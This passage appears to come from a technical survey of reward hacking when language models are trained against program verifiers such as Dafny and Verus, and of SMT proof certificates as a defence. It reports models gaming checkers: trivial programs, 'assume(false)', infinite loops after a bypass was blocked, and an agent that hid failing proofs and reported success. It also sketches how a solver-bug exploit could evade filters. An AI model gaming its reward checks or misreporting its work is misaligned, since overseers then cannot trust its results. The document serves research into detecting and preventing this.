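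A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. The researchers detect this with a second check that renames the trains and cars but leaves their properties unchanged, so a genuine rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed trains. In the run with the original check, the scores on the original check and on the renamed trains rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renamed trains, the gap stayed close to zero.

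This is strong evidence that training can produce an exploit from a small weakness in a deterministic checker, at least in one pair of runs. It differs from a solver bug because the checker worked as programmed, so the error was in the specification, and because the same trick worked on every problem.

Helff and colleagues also tested existing models. The table shows results on the 250 hardest problems. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

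| Model | Found a genuine rule | Number of shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 58% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano fits the earlier calculation well because it rarely found a genuine rule, so shortcuts made up almost all of its accepted answers. But low ability alone did not lead to shortcuts; the model also had to find the trick. GPT-4o and the low-effort version of GPT-5 mini had low ability but did not take shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 used the trick, while OLMo-3, which had a shorter period of reinforcement learning, did not. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

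### Fuzzing the checker before training

Developers can also look for exploits before a policy learns them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed the programs that assign rewards. Ray wrote faulty and strict checkers for math answers, structured commands and short programs, then generated wrong outputs designed to fool them. One faulty math checker accepted any output whose first number was correct, even if the final answer was wrong.

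The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none of them. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be.

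Ray then had simple search programs choose from a fixed collection of answer templates, using only the reward. On the math task, they found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four attempts in all 100. By the formula for repeated attempts, the 94% figure corresponds to a probability of about 0.76 per attempt. The result shows how quickly search finds a common error in a collection that already contains exploits. It is weak evidence about a solver bug that might appear once in a million programs, and Ray did not train a language model.

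The method transfers more easily than the numbers. A developer could send a verifier large numbers of programs known to be wrong and investigate each one it accepts. Philipp's test with 492 altered Verus programs was a small version of this. Unlike solver fuzzing, this approach covers only errors a policy could reach through the front end.

### Planted exploits that models rarely learned

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the opposite experience. EleutherAI, a research organisation that works on open language models, wanted to produce reward hacking to test ways of detecting it. It built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether a solution was really correct.

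The exploits ranged from inserting a particular string as a comment to changing the inputs the verifier used to calculate the expected results. The problem descriptions also contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that a model could in principle use to work out the exploit.

The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models either one attempt or several with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run that EleutherAI describes, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the supposed hacks in that run were genuine attempts that were incorrect but happened to pass weak tests.

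This failure deserves as much weight as the successful demonstrations. It shows that a faulty verifier doesn't always lead to hacking, even when the policy has many chances to exploit it. The exploits were present throughout the dataset and came with hints, so they should have been far easier to find than an accidental bug in Z3. If models often fail to learn exploits under those conditions, triggering a solver bug once is unlikely to be enough to teach a model to exploit it.

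Not all models behave like Qwen 3, however. In a further experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When the prompt did not ask for them, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

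*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that tested their answer, and they could alter that file. According to Gupta and Joshi, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on six models that had first been trained on another model's transcripts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

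Altering a test file works on every puzzle, so this exploit was more useful than most solver bugs would be. The result is still relevant to a policy exposed to public bug reports, because a small amount of earlier exposure was enough to start some models cheating early in training. If exposure to bug reports raised the chance of triggering a solver bug in a rollout from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected wait for the first success would fall from a million rollouts to a thousand.

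## What models did when trained or tested against Dafny and Verus

Tan trained models on verdicts from Dafny itself, whereas planted exploits and weakened answer checkers only imitate a program verifier. Much of the gain in the first run seems to have come from specifications that were too weak or that contained the answer. The exploits Tan describes did not require an error in Z3.

### The first Dafny run

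*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects formal specifications to test whether language models can write code and prove that it meets them. Tan took 883 Dafny tasks from this collection, all based on programming problems from the older APPS benchmark, and used 618 for training and 265 for validation. Bursuc and colleagues had also generated 883 Dafny tasks from APPS, but only 677 passed their quality checks. Tan's first run therefore probably included about 200 tasks that had failed those checks.

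The policy, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had to fill in an empty method body. A script compiled each program with verification turned off and then ran the verifier. The script also compared the specification with the original and searched for bypasses such as `assume false`.

The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 updates, then slipped to 0.539 by update 500, while the training reward reached 0.752. Tan reports the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%. These percentages are mean rewards, which can be higher than the pass rates because a program that compiled without verifying could earn 0.1. If a share v of the programs verified, the mean reward was between v and v + 0.1(1 − v). At a mean of 0.581, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

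Tan inspected the logged outputs for five validation tasks to find out where the gain came from. The programs that verified were often very short, and the outputs soon settled into fixed templates.

### A rewarded program that ignores its inputs

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, gives the method two integers and a list. Its precondition, a statement that must hold whenever other code calls the method, is that these inputs pass a test named `ValidInput`. The postcondition and the policy's one-line body are:

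```
ensures result >= 0
{ result := 0; }
```

Dafny in essence asks Z3 whether this formula has a solution:

ValidInput(n, k, L) ∧ result = 0 ∧ result < 0

No number is both equal to 0 and less than 0, so unsat is correct however `ValidInput` is defined. The script then detects no change to the specification and no bypass in the body, so the program earns the full reward. The program returns 0 for every input, so it doesn't solve the packing problem, but it would count as a strict success under Tan's definition. Tan discovered the exploit only by reading the program.

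Another task, Farm-area, had the opposite fault. Its specification defined a function for the remaining area, ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal that function's value, so the policy just called the function. The program returns the right answer, so it isn't a false acceptance in the same sense, but the policy skipped the work the task was meant to teach. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this with ghost functions, which a specification can use but running code cannot call. The specification also multiplies two variables, so a task can contain non-linear arithmetic before the policy adds any.

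Five tasks out of 265 are too few to show what share of the gain came from exploits. Tan later filtered the benchmark, leaving 196 of its 677 APPS tasks. That suggests the problem was widespread, although the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

### Training on stricter tasks

Tan filtered all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark using ratings from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored each specification from 0 to 3 on how well it matched the task's description, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. This left 1,149 tasks, with 919 for training and 230 for testing. The filter still allowed specifications that gave away some of the solution.

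Tan trained the seven-billion-parameter model on these tasks, then a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The larger model could make up to four attempts and received Dafny's error messages between them. Its reward was 1 for succeeding on the first attempt and 0.75 on the second, falling to about 0.42 on the fourth. The penalty for changing the specification or using a bypass was 0.5.

| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before training | Best | Final |
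|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original tasks | mean reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7B model, filtered tasks | mean reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| 30B model, filtered tasks | share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Tan's abstract says the pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these are final results from two different systems, and they use different measures. The 9.7% is a mean reward, which could in principle have come almost entirely from programs that compiled but did not verify. The larger model's own improvement, from 5.4% to 31.1%, is better evidence that training on the verifier's results worked.

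In that run, 90 of 320 validation episodes ended in a verified program, and in 87 of those the first attempt succeeded. In the training logs, 558 episodes began with a failed attempt. Only 14 of them ended in success, while in 293 the policy went on to submit empty or nearly empty code. In one of those 293, the policy first wrote a substantial loop, then replaced the whole program with an empty body when Dafny could not prove the loop invariant.

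Nothing in these episodes suggests that a policy was probing the verifier for weaknesses. An occasional success could still have been a solver exploit, because Z3's verdict determined which episodes counted as successes.

### Exploits in Verus and weak specifications in Dafny

Models had already tried shortcuts in Verus in 2024, when researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them. *AutoVerus* (Yang et al., 2024) gave GPT-4o finished Rust code with a specification and asked it to add the hints that Verus needs for a proof. The model produced 2,637 candidates for 150 tasks, and a filter rejected 326 of them (12.4%) as unsafe, meaning that they had changed the code or the specification. The 12.4% includes candidates that would have failed verification anyway, so it isn't a rate of successful cheating. Some of the changes may have been accidents.

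*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives a clearer account of a model exploiting a verifier. The system uses Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. It never changes the model's weights, but it adds successful translations to later prompts as examples, so a trick that works once can spread much as it would in reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the system's filters and ran it on 100 programs, the model produced a single program containing `assume(false)`. After the system reused that program as an example, the model soon included the statement in all its programs.

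After the researchers blocked that statement, the model switched to trivial specifications and a rarely used debugging feature that permits infinite loops. A function that loops forever can pass verification because it never returns, so it can't violate its postcondition.

This is the best evidence that closing one exploit can lead a model to another. But all the exploits Aggarwal and colleagues describe used weak specifications or features of Verus, and none required a wrong answer from Z3. Philipp mentions a more recent industrial case in which a coding agent used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success.

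*Re:Form* trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code, the reverse of the usual task. The training data contained about 20,000 functions, with specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and checked by Dafny. Because trivially weak specifications also verify, *Re:Form* compared each verified specification with a reference version and separately counted those that were stronger than the reference. The share of stronger specifications grew with reinforcement learning, so the models were not only producing weak specifications that earned the verification reward.

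### What the filters can notice

Most systems now check for more than a "verified" message. The table shows which checks they use and whether any could reveal an incorrect unsat result.

| System | Checks | Could they reveal a wrong unsat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's runs | changed specifications, bypasses, weak or leaky tasks | no |
| *SpecRL* | any `assume` statement, changed code | no |
| AutoVerus | changed code or specifications, `assume` and `admit` | no |
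| AlphaVerus | known bypasses, mismatch with the original program, specifications that trivial programs satisfy | only by accident |
| Vericoding benchmark | known bypasses, protected specifications, a few programs read by people | only if someone reads an affected program closely |

Searching for particular text is the simplest check and the easiest to evade. A search for `assume false` would miss `assume 0 == 1`, which has the same effect, so banning every `assume` is safer. AutoVerus also removes all the proof hints and checks that the remaining Rust code matches the original.

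AlphaVerus has a language model write trivial programs, such as one that always returns an empty array, and test them against each new specification. If one verifies, the system discards the specification as too weak. It would do the same if a trivial program verified because of a solver bug, which would avoid the false acceptance but wrongly treat the specification as the cause.

Bursuc and colleagues used a script to look for known forms of cheating and also inspected up to five successful programs for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications in that sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. They found no cheating beyond what the script had caught. The sample contained at most 80 Dafny and Verus programs in total. If one accepted program in a thousand exploited a solver bug, a random sample of 80 would have about an 8% chance of including one.

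Even filters against known bypasses can fail. Philipp tested the safeguards of an AI-built verification system by inserting seven defects. Two of four hidden bypasses and two of three changes to protected specifications got through. After repairs, the safeguards stopped all seven, but the repairs had targeted those same defects.

### How a solver exploit could pass unnoticed

Tan, Aggarwal and colleagues, and Bursuc and colleagues describe no case of a policy exploiting a soundness bug in an SMT solver during training. Philipp had good reason to cite such a case when arguing that rewarded agents will look for solver bugs, but both examples of cheating given with that argument involve assumptions. The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because few of the checks could have detected one.

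Suppose a policy learns to write a false assertion that Z3 wrongly reports as proved. Dafny and Verus can use an assertion as a fact once it is proved. If the assertion contradicts what is already known at that point, one wrong `unsat` would make an ordinary `assert` act as a hidden `assume false`, even if all of Z3's later answers were correct.

The policy could put this assertion into the faulty `Max` that returns the smaller number. The program would then count as a strict success, since its postcondition is unchanged and it contains no `assume`. Performance on the validation tasks could also improve, because the same version of Z3 checks them. To the researchers, the policy would seem to be getting better at writing verified code.

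Some of Tan's diagnostics might reveal the exploit. They measured how similar the outputs were at different stages of training, so an assertion repeated in many programs could stand out. Someone would still have to recognise that the assertion was false and not mistake it for a harmless hint of the kind verified programs often contain.

Running the programs would be a more direct check. `Max(0, 1)` would return 0 instead of 1. The original APPS problems come with test cases, which developers could convert for the Dafny tasks and withhold from the policy. These tests would also catch the Cowbell program if they included an input whose answer wasn't 0. But they wouldn't identify the cause, and they wouldn't help with tasks like those in AutoVerus, where the code is given and the model writes only the proof. There, a model could use an exploit to earn a reward for a false proof of a correct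 program.

### Whether closing cheaper exploits exposes the solver

Solver bugs will probably matter little because models can find easier exploits. Returning 0 or writing `assume(false)` takes one line, and a model can stumble on either without knowing anything about Z3. A solver exploit requires an unusual formula that also survives the verifier's translation. Once a policy earns full reward from an easier trick, it gains nothing by finding a harder one. Filters have not removed all the easier tricks. Tan's filter relied on a language model's judgement and let some through.

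Models are also getting better at honest proofs, which reduces the advantage of cheating. On an older set of Dafny verification tasks, Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues found in *VeruSAGE* that their best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of 849 proof tasks from real Verus projects. On this view, solver bugs will remain a minor concern, and developers should work on better specifications instead.

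The opposing argument is that easy exploits dominate only until developers remove them. Once a filter denies reward for `assume(false)`, training can favour whatever exploits the filter misses, and AlphaVerus has shown a model moving from one exploit to the next. Filtering out weak specifications also leaves harder tasks, and the policy can pass a larger share of these only if the verifier wrongly accepts its program. A solver exploit might work on many tasks and would pass every filter that examines only the program text and the specification. The policy that gave up after failed attempts was a fairly small model with no direct access to Z3. A stronger agent that could run the solver and had read public bug reports might keep searching.

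Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the number of false acceptances caused by solver bugs with their share of all false acceptances. Suppose that a million programs include 1,000 false acceptances from weak specifications and one from a solver bug. If better filtering removes 999 of the 1,000, the solver bug's share rises from about 0.1% to 50%, although the policy exploits it no more often than before. To show that the policy had shifted towards exploiting the solver, the number of solver exploits would have to grow, not just their share.

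An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same policy on the same hard tasks, one with easier exploits available and one with them blocked. Both would use a version of Z3 with a known soundness bug that programs in the verifier's language can trigger, because finding no exploits would prove little without such a bug. Researchers would save every query behind an accepted program and recheck the answers with a method that doesn't share the bug. If the policy neglects solver bugs only because easier exploits are available, blocking those exploits should make wrong unsat answers more common as training continues. If solver bugs are too hard to find, wrong unsat answers should stay near zero in both runs.

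All the cheating that these studies describe used easier exploits than solver soundness bugs, so the evidence so far suggests that the easier exploits matter more. But this evidence comes mostly from small or older models, and none of the training runs combined well-filtered tasks with an independent check of the solver's answers.

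## Proof certificates and independent checkers

A proof certificate lets a second program, the proof checker, check an unsat result without solving the problem again. The checker tests each step of the proof against a fixed list of rules. Valid steps can't lead from a satisfiable formula to a contradiction, so the certificate for a wrong unsat result must contain at least one step that is invalid or has no justification. The checker can be far smaller than the solver because it doesn't have to search for a proof.

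Like Dafny and Verus, some recent AI systems accept an unsat result without a proof certificate. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose functions that would prove a control system stable or safe. It accepts a proposal if, for every mathematical condition, either a solver returns unsat or Lean's kernel accepts a proof. In one example, cvc5 and Z3 settled three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and cvc5 timed out on it, so a model proved it in Lean. If cvc5 had wrongly returned unsat, the system would have accepted the condition without further checks. Winterer and Su found a formula with a cosine for which an older version of cvc5 made this error.

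### A refutation from equality

Philipp illustrates certificates with three statements that can't all be true: a equals b, a has property p, and b does not have property p. A simplified certificate has five steps. Each step is a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must be true.

1. a = b (from the query)
2. p(a) (from the query)
3. ¬p(b) (from the query)
4. ¬(a = b) ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b) (congruence)
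5. the empty clause (from 1, 2, 4 and 3)

Congruence is the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. For step 4, the checker only has to confirm that p appears on both sides and that the clause includes the equation between the two inputs. If the solver had written p(c) instead of p(b), the checker would find no equation between a and c and would reject the step.

Step 5 uses unit propagation, the rule that when all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Clause 1 makes a = b true and clause 2 makes p(a) true, so p(b) is the only statement in clause 4 that can be true. But clause 3 makes p(b) false, so the clauses contradict one another. The certificate records this as the empty clause, which contains no statements and so can't be true.

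The numbers after step 5 are a hint that lists the clauses in the order the checker needs them, so it doesn't have to search. Philipp took this idea from LRAT, a certificate format for solvers that handle only true-or-false variables. The actual certificate from Philipp's version of Z3 has eight steps, because Z3 first derives that p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value and then takes extra steps to turn this into clauses.

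### A refutation from arithmetic

Suppose a query requires x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 4. To refute it, write each inequality with the variables on the left and "≤" in the middle:

- −x ≤ −3
- −y ≤ −2
- x + y ≤ 4

Adding the three inequalities cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The certificate is the list of multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and tests whether the resulting inequality is false.

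The multipliers depend on the problem. If the third condition were 2x + 3y ≤ 11, the multipliers would be 2, 3 and 1, and the sum would again be 0 ≤ −1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers. They can't be negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality. In a certificate, the result becomes the clause that at least one of the three inequalities is false, and unit propagation then derives the empty clause.

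The same method exposes the arithmetic error imagined earlier for the faulty `Max`. There, the solver wrongly derived that a < b, c = a and c < b cannot all hold. To certify this, it would need multipliers for these three lines:

- a − b < 0
- c − b < 0
- c − a = 0

The variable b appears only in the two inequalities, with a minus sign in each. Since their multipliers can't be negative, b cancels only if both multipliers are zero. That leaves only the equation c − a = 0, which is not a contradiction. No valid certificate exists, so the checker would reject the lemma whatever multipliers the solver supplied.

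Proofs about integers need one more rule, for rounding bounds. The formula x > 3 ∧ x < 4 has real solutions, so no multipliers can refute it without rounding. But if x is an integer, x > 3 implies x ≥ 4, and adding −x ≤ −4 to x < 4 gives 0 < 0. Philipp's format records such rounding as a separate kind of step.

### What makes other steps harder to certify

Linear arithmetic and equality need only a few kinds of certificate, but solvers use many other kinds of reasoning. Proofs from cvc5 use more than 662 rules. When developers add a rule, the solver has to record where it applied the rule, and the checker has to implement it correctly.

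Preprocessing is difficult to certify because it changes the formula before the main search begins. A certificate that started from the simplified formula would not prove anything about the original, so the solver has to justify every simplification. This often made solvers slower. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (2022), which describes cvc5's proof system, reports that earlier SMT solvers often had to turn off important solving techniques to produce proofs, and that their proofs contained large steps that were hard to check.

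A checker can verify a simplification by converting both sides to the same standard form. For example, if a solver replaces 2(x + 1) with x + x + 2, the checker expands both expressions to 2x + 2 and accepts the step without needing to know how the solver found it. This works well for sums and products, but other simplifications need their own rules. Rewriters, the solver components that make these simplifications, were among the weak spots in the OpFuzz campaign, so errors were common in some of the steps that are hard to certify.

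Solvers handle quantifiers with two kinds of step. If a formula holds for all j, the solver can apply it to any particular value. Finding a useful value may be hard, but the checker only has to compare the general formula with the particular one. If a formula holds for some j, the solver gives that j a new name. The checker must confirm that the name is new, because reusing an existing name would add an assumption about something else. The invalid string lemma that Kim and colleagues found in cvc5 involved a similar mistake about an auxiliary symbol.

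Strings and non-linear arithmetic rely on many specialised lemmas. A typical cvc5 rule for products states that, for real numbers x and y and constants a and b,

xy ≤ bx + ay − ab

holds exactly when one of x − a and y − b is at most zero and the other is at least zero. This is easy to confirm, because moving everything to the left gives (x − a)(y − b) ≤ 0. But it is only one rule, and a proof that also uses other lemmas about products needs a checkable rule for each of them.

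When the solver has no checkable justification for a step, it can leave a hole, where the certificate gives the step's result without a proof. The step may be a sound simplification or the error that caused a wrong unsat, and the checker can't distinguish the two. Even if the checker verifies thousands of other steps, a certificate with one hole still relies on the solver being right about that step.

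### Checking proofs from cvc5

*Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) notes that several solvers can produce proofs for at least some theories, but none of the proposed formats has become a standard. cvc5 can write proofs in its own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), or in Alethe, which several tools share. The format determines which checkers can read the proof.

Ethos, a checker written in C++, reads CPC proofs and applies cvc5's proof rules, which developers define separately in a language called Eunoia. An error in either Ethos or the rule definitions could make Ethos accept an invalid proof. *eo2lp* (Dunne and Burel, 2026) describes Eunoia as the "spiritual successor" of Alethe. Dunne and Burel are working on a translation from Eunoia to LambdaPi, a proof tool with a small code base, which could provide a second way to check the same proofs.

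*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) instead turns each CPC proof into a proof that Lean's kernel can check. It handles 163 of the CPC rules with general theorems, another 37 with small proof-building programs, and five with calculations verified in Lean. If any of these components produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. But Lean-SMT covers only about 30% of the CPC rules and does not yet support bit-vectors, floating-point numbers or strings.

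SMTCoq takes a third approach. Its developers proved the checker itself correct in Coq, another proof assistant, and then automatically translated it into OCaml. Users have to trust both Coq and that translation. SMTCoq reads proofs from the solver veriT, but only from versions up to 2016. The developers have to update the correctness proof whenever the proof format changes.

Mohamed and colleagues compared the three on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 solver competition. The problems covered functions without a built-in meaning and linear arithmetic over integers and real numbers. Each pair of solver and checker had a combined 20 minutes per problem. The table shows how many proofs the solver produced and how many the checker accepted.

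| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Accepted, including proofs with holes | Accepted without holes | Accepted without holes, quantifier-free problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 | 6,892 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 | 4,869 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs it received, but only 84% if proofs with holes don't count. The stricter figure matters for a reward because a policy could learn to write programs whose proofs depend on a hole. Lean-SMT's stricter figure is 65%, and it usually took no more than ten times as long as Ethos. SMTCoq was fast and accepted every proof that veriT produced, but veriT's proofs covered only 17% of all the problems and 35% of those without quantifiers.

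In this comparison, Ethos and Lean-SMT each fully checked a larger share of proofs for problems with quantifiers than for problems without them. The shares were about 90% and 75% for Ethos, and about 75% and 53% for Lean-SMT. The two groups contain different problems, so quantifiers may not be the cause of the difference. The result is still encouraging for program verification, where quantifiers are common.

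The results don't transfer directly to Dafny or Verus because the solver and the problems differ. Both verifiers use Z3, which does not produce CPC proofs. Verus queries also typically combine functions without a built-in meaning, linear arithmetic and data types, a combination that Mohamed and colleagues did not test. Logos, a newer checker for cvc5's proofs, is a verified program in Lean, but Shah and colleagues give no figures for its coverage or speed.

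### Alethe, Isabelle and Z3's own proofs

Carcara, a checker written in Rust, reads Alethe proofs and can expand steps that a solver recorded in too little detail. According to Philipp, Carcara is unverified and skips some steps. Shah and colleagues write that Alethe supports fewer theories than CPC.

The best recent figures for Carcara come from neural-network verification. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a tool that proves properties of neural networks, for example that an output stays within certain limits for all inputs in a given range. The tool writes Alethe proofs based on multipliers like those in the arithmetic example, and more than 99% of the proofs passed their checks. The tool gave one wrong answer, and checking the proof identified steps that could have caused it. This is direct evidence that certificates can expose a real error, but it is little guide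 to coverage for program verifiers, because the neural-network problems involved only linear arithmetic with many case distinctions and the proofs did not cover preprocessing.

Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean and Coq, can also reconstruct Alethe proofs so that its own kernel checks them. Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes problems to external provers, uses this method with veriT. Mohamed and colleagues tested it on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer generated from Isabelle projects. veriT produced 2,211 proofs, and Isabelle reconstructed 2,180 (98.6%). On the same problems, cvc5 produced 2,868 proofs, and Lean-SMT fully checked 2,847. Lean-SMT took under a second for 98% of them and under five seconds for the rest. Isabelle was faster on short proofs but slowed more as proofs grew.

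These success rates are much higher than Lean-SMT's 65% on the competition problems, so coverage depends strongly on the choice of problems. Both tools were built for goals from proof assistants, such as the Sledgehammer problems.

Z3 can write proofs in its own format. Shah and colleagues describe these proofs as coarse-grained and say they don't cover all of Z3's theories and features. Producing them can also prevent Z3 from solving a query in time. Shah and colleagues measured this on queries from existing projects, all of which developers had already verified with Z3. The table gives the percentage of queries that each solver answered with unsat within 60 seconds.

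| Solver | Verus (4,086 queries) | Dafny (11,674 queries) | F* (3,195 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 without proofs | 99.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Z3 with proofs | 97.7 | 66.5 | 97.7 |
| cvc5 with proofs | 95.3 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| Sundance with proofs | 90.2 | 73.7 | 56.7 |

Z3 lost almost a third of its Dafny results when proofs were turned on, so a training setup like Tan's would lose many correct programs before any proof was checked. For Verus, the loss was only about two percentage points at 60 seconds. But Z3 with proofs solved only 62.1% of the Verus queries within one second, so a setup with a short time limit would lose more.

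### A small solver that always writes proofs

Sundance, which Shah and colleagues presented in November 2026, avoids many of these problems because it omits non-linear arithmetic, bit-vectors and strings, and does hardly any preprocessing. It also leaves out Gomory cuts, the arithmetic technique that Z3 misapplied in one of the bugs Mansur and colleagues found.

Sundance combines an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL, with separate modules for equality, arithmetic and quantifiers. The modules communicate with CaDiCaL only by sending it clauses. For example, when the equality module finds that the current assignment contradicts congruence, it sends a clause that rules out the conflicting combination of values. To produce a proof, Sundance records every clause that the modules send or CaDiCaL derives. This recording adds almost no time, and developers can replace a module without designing a new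 proof system, because the new module only has to send valid clauses.

The proof format, an extension of eDRAT, distinguishes clauses from the query, clauses that follow from a theory, and clauses that follow from earlier ones by propositional reasoning. A set of tools called Valido checks the proof and can use other SMT solvers to check the clauses that depend on a theory. Relying on these solvers makes the check weaker than one with a verified checker, because a solver could wrongly accept an invalid clause. However, the solver receives only a single clause, which offers far fewer opportunities for error than a query of several thousand lines.

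Sundance's speed makes it a plausible choice for training. Within one second it solved 75.4% of the Verus queries in the table above, compared with 62.1% for Z3 with proofs and 60.7% for cvc5 with proofs. Shah and colleagues checked Sundance's proofs for every query it solved, and all passed except one, whose check timed out. They do not report checking the proofs from Z3 and cvc5.

Counting unsupported queries lowers Sundance's coverage. It supports 91.3% of the queries from the Verus projects in the table and solves 90.2% of those, or about 82% of the total. By the same calculation, it covers about 69% of the Dafny queries and 55% of the F* queries. The test favours Z3, because developers had rewritten these programs until Z3 could verify them. A policy trained with Sundance could adapt to Sundance in the same way, so it might lose less reward than these percentages suggest.

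### Certificates for Verus

Philipp kept Z3 as the solver and added certificates. Z3 writes its steps in a new format. The format covers the congruence and arithmetic steps shown above, instances of "for all" statements, rules for data types and integer division, and a rule about the signs of products for non-linear arithmetic. Where Z3 can't justify a step, it writes a hole, which always fails the check.

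The checker works backwards from the empty clause through the hints to find the steps that the refutation uses. All of these must pass, but an unused step can fail without affecting the result. Every assumption among the used steps must be a constraint in force in the query at that point. If Z3 used any other assumption, the certificate would refute a different set of constraints, and the query would not count as certified.

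Two programs check each certificate. Isabelle generated one from a formal definition with a correctness proof. AI agents wrote the other in Rust for speed and verified it with Verus. Philipp counts a query as certified only if both programs accept its certificate. Bit-vector queries have only one checker. A program translates the query into a formula about individual bits, CaDiCaL refutes this formula, and a verified checker tests CaDiCaL's proof.

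Verus relies on Z3, so using it to verify a checker for Z3's answers looks circular. Philipp therefore ran the certificate checks on all the queries that Z3 had answered during the checkers' verification. The Isabelle version supports this step independently because its correctness proof does not depend on Z3 or Verus.

A certificate shows that a query is unsatisfiable, not that Verus translated the program correctly. Philipp also checks the last stage of the translation, in which Verus turns its intermediate code into the query. A separate program repeats this stage and compares the result with what Verus sent to Z3. The earlier stages, from Rust to the intermediate code, remain unchecked.

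A reader would have to trust about 5,200 lines of the SMT checkers, including definitions, parsers and output code, compared with about 519,000 lines in Z3. This comparison somewhat favors the checkers, because they also depend on Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and Verus's front end. Certificates are still worth having, because people can much more realistically review a few thousand lines of definitions than all of Z3.

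### What the Verus results establish

All 3,726 queries from the 20 crates passed, 3,710 of them through both SMT checkers and 16 through the bit-vector route. The total checking time was close to Verus's running time, but the ratio varied widely between crates. The times below come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

| Code | Queries | Verus (seconds) | Checking with four threads (seconds) |
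|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs | 1,944 | 75.0 | 544.9 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,290.9 | 743.2 |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 17.7 | 31.6 |
| 17 example crates | 193 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,404.7 | 1,345.3 |

The SMT checker accounts for over 90% of Verus's time, and it is the only entry that was faster to check than to verify. For the rest of the code, checking took about five times as long as verification. Certifying many ordinary programs during training is therefore likely to cause a larger slowdown than the total suggests.

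The checking time would still be manageable. Checking took about 0.4 seconds per verified function on average. One of Tan's runs made about 200,000 calls to Dafny. Checking a proof for every call would take about 23 hours on Philipp's laptop if each program contained one function and a Dafny proof took as long to check as a Verus proof. The setup would need to check only the programs that had passed the verifier, and it could spread the work over many machines.

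Verified checkers can also be fast. On large proofs about Boolean formulas, Philipp's verified LRAT checker matched the speed of the best unverified checker on a single thread, and took 38% of that time with eight threads.

The 100% coverage is less informative than the cost because the agents extended the certificate format until it handled everything in the 20 crates. The crates were therefore used for development as well as testing. Philipp says the result shows that the format covers the code it was built for.

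Verus's standard library gives a slightly better estimate, since it was written outside Philipp's project. The checkers certified 95.9% of its proof obligations, all but the 87 mentioned earlier. Even this figure may not hold for programs that a policy writes, because a library has an unusual mix of proofs and its developers had no reason to favour or avoid steps that Z3 can't certify.

### What happens to the reward

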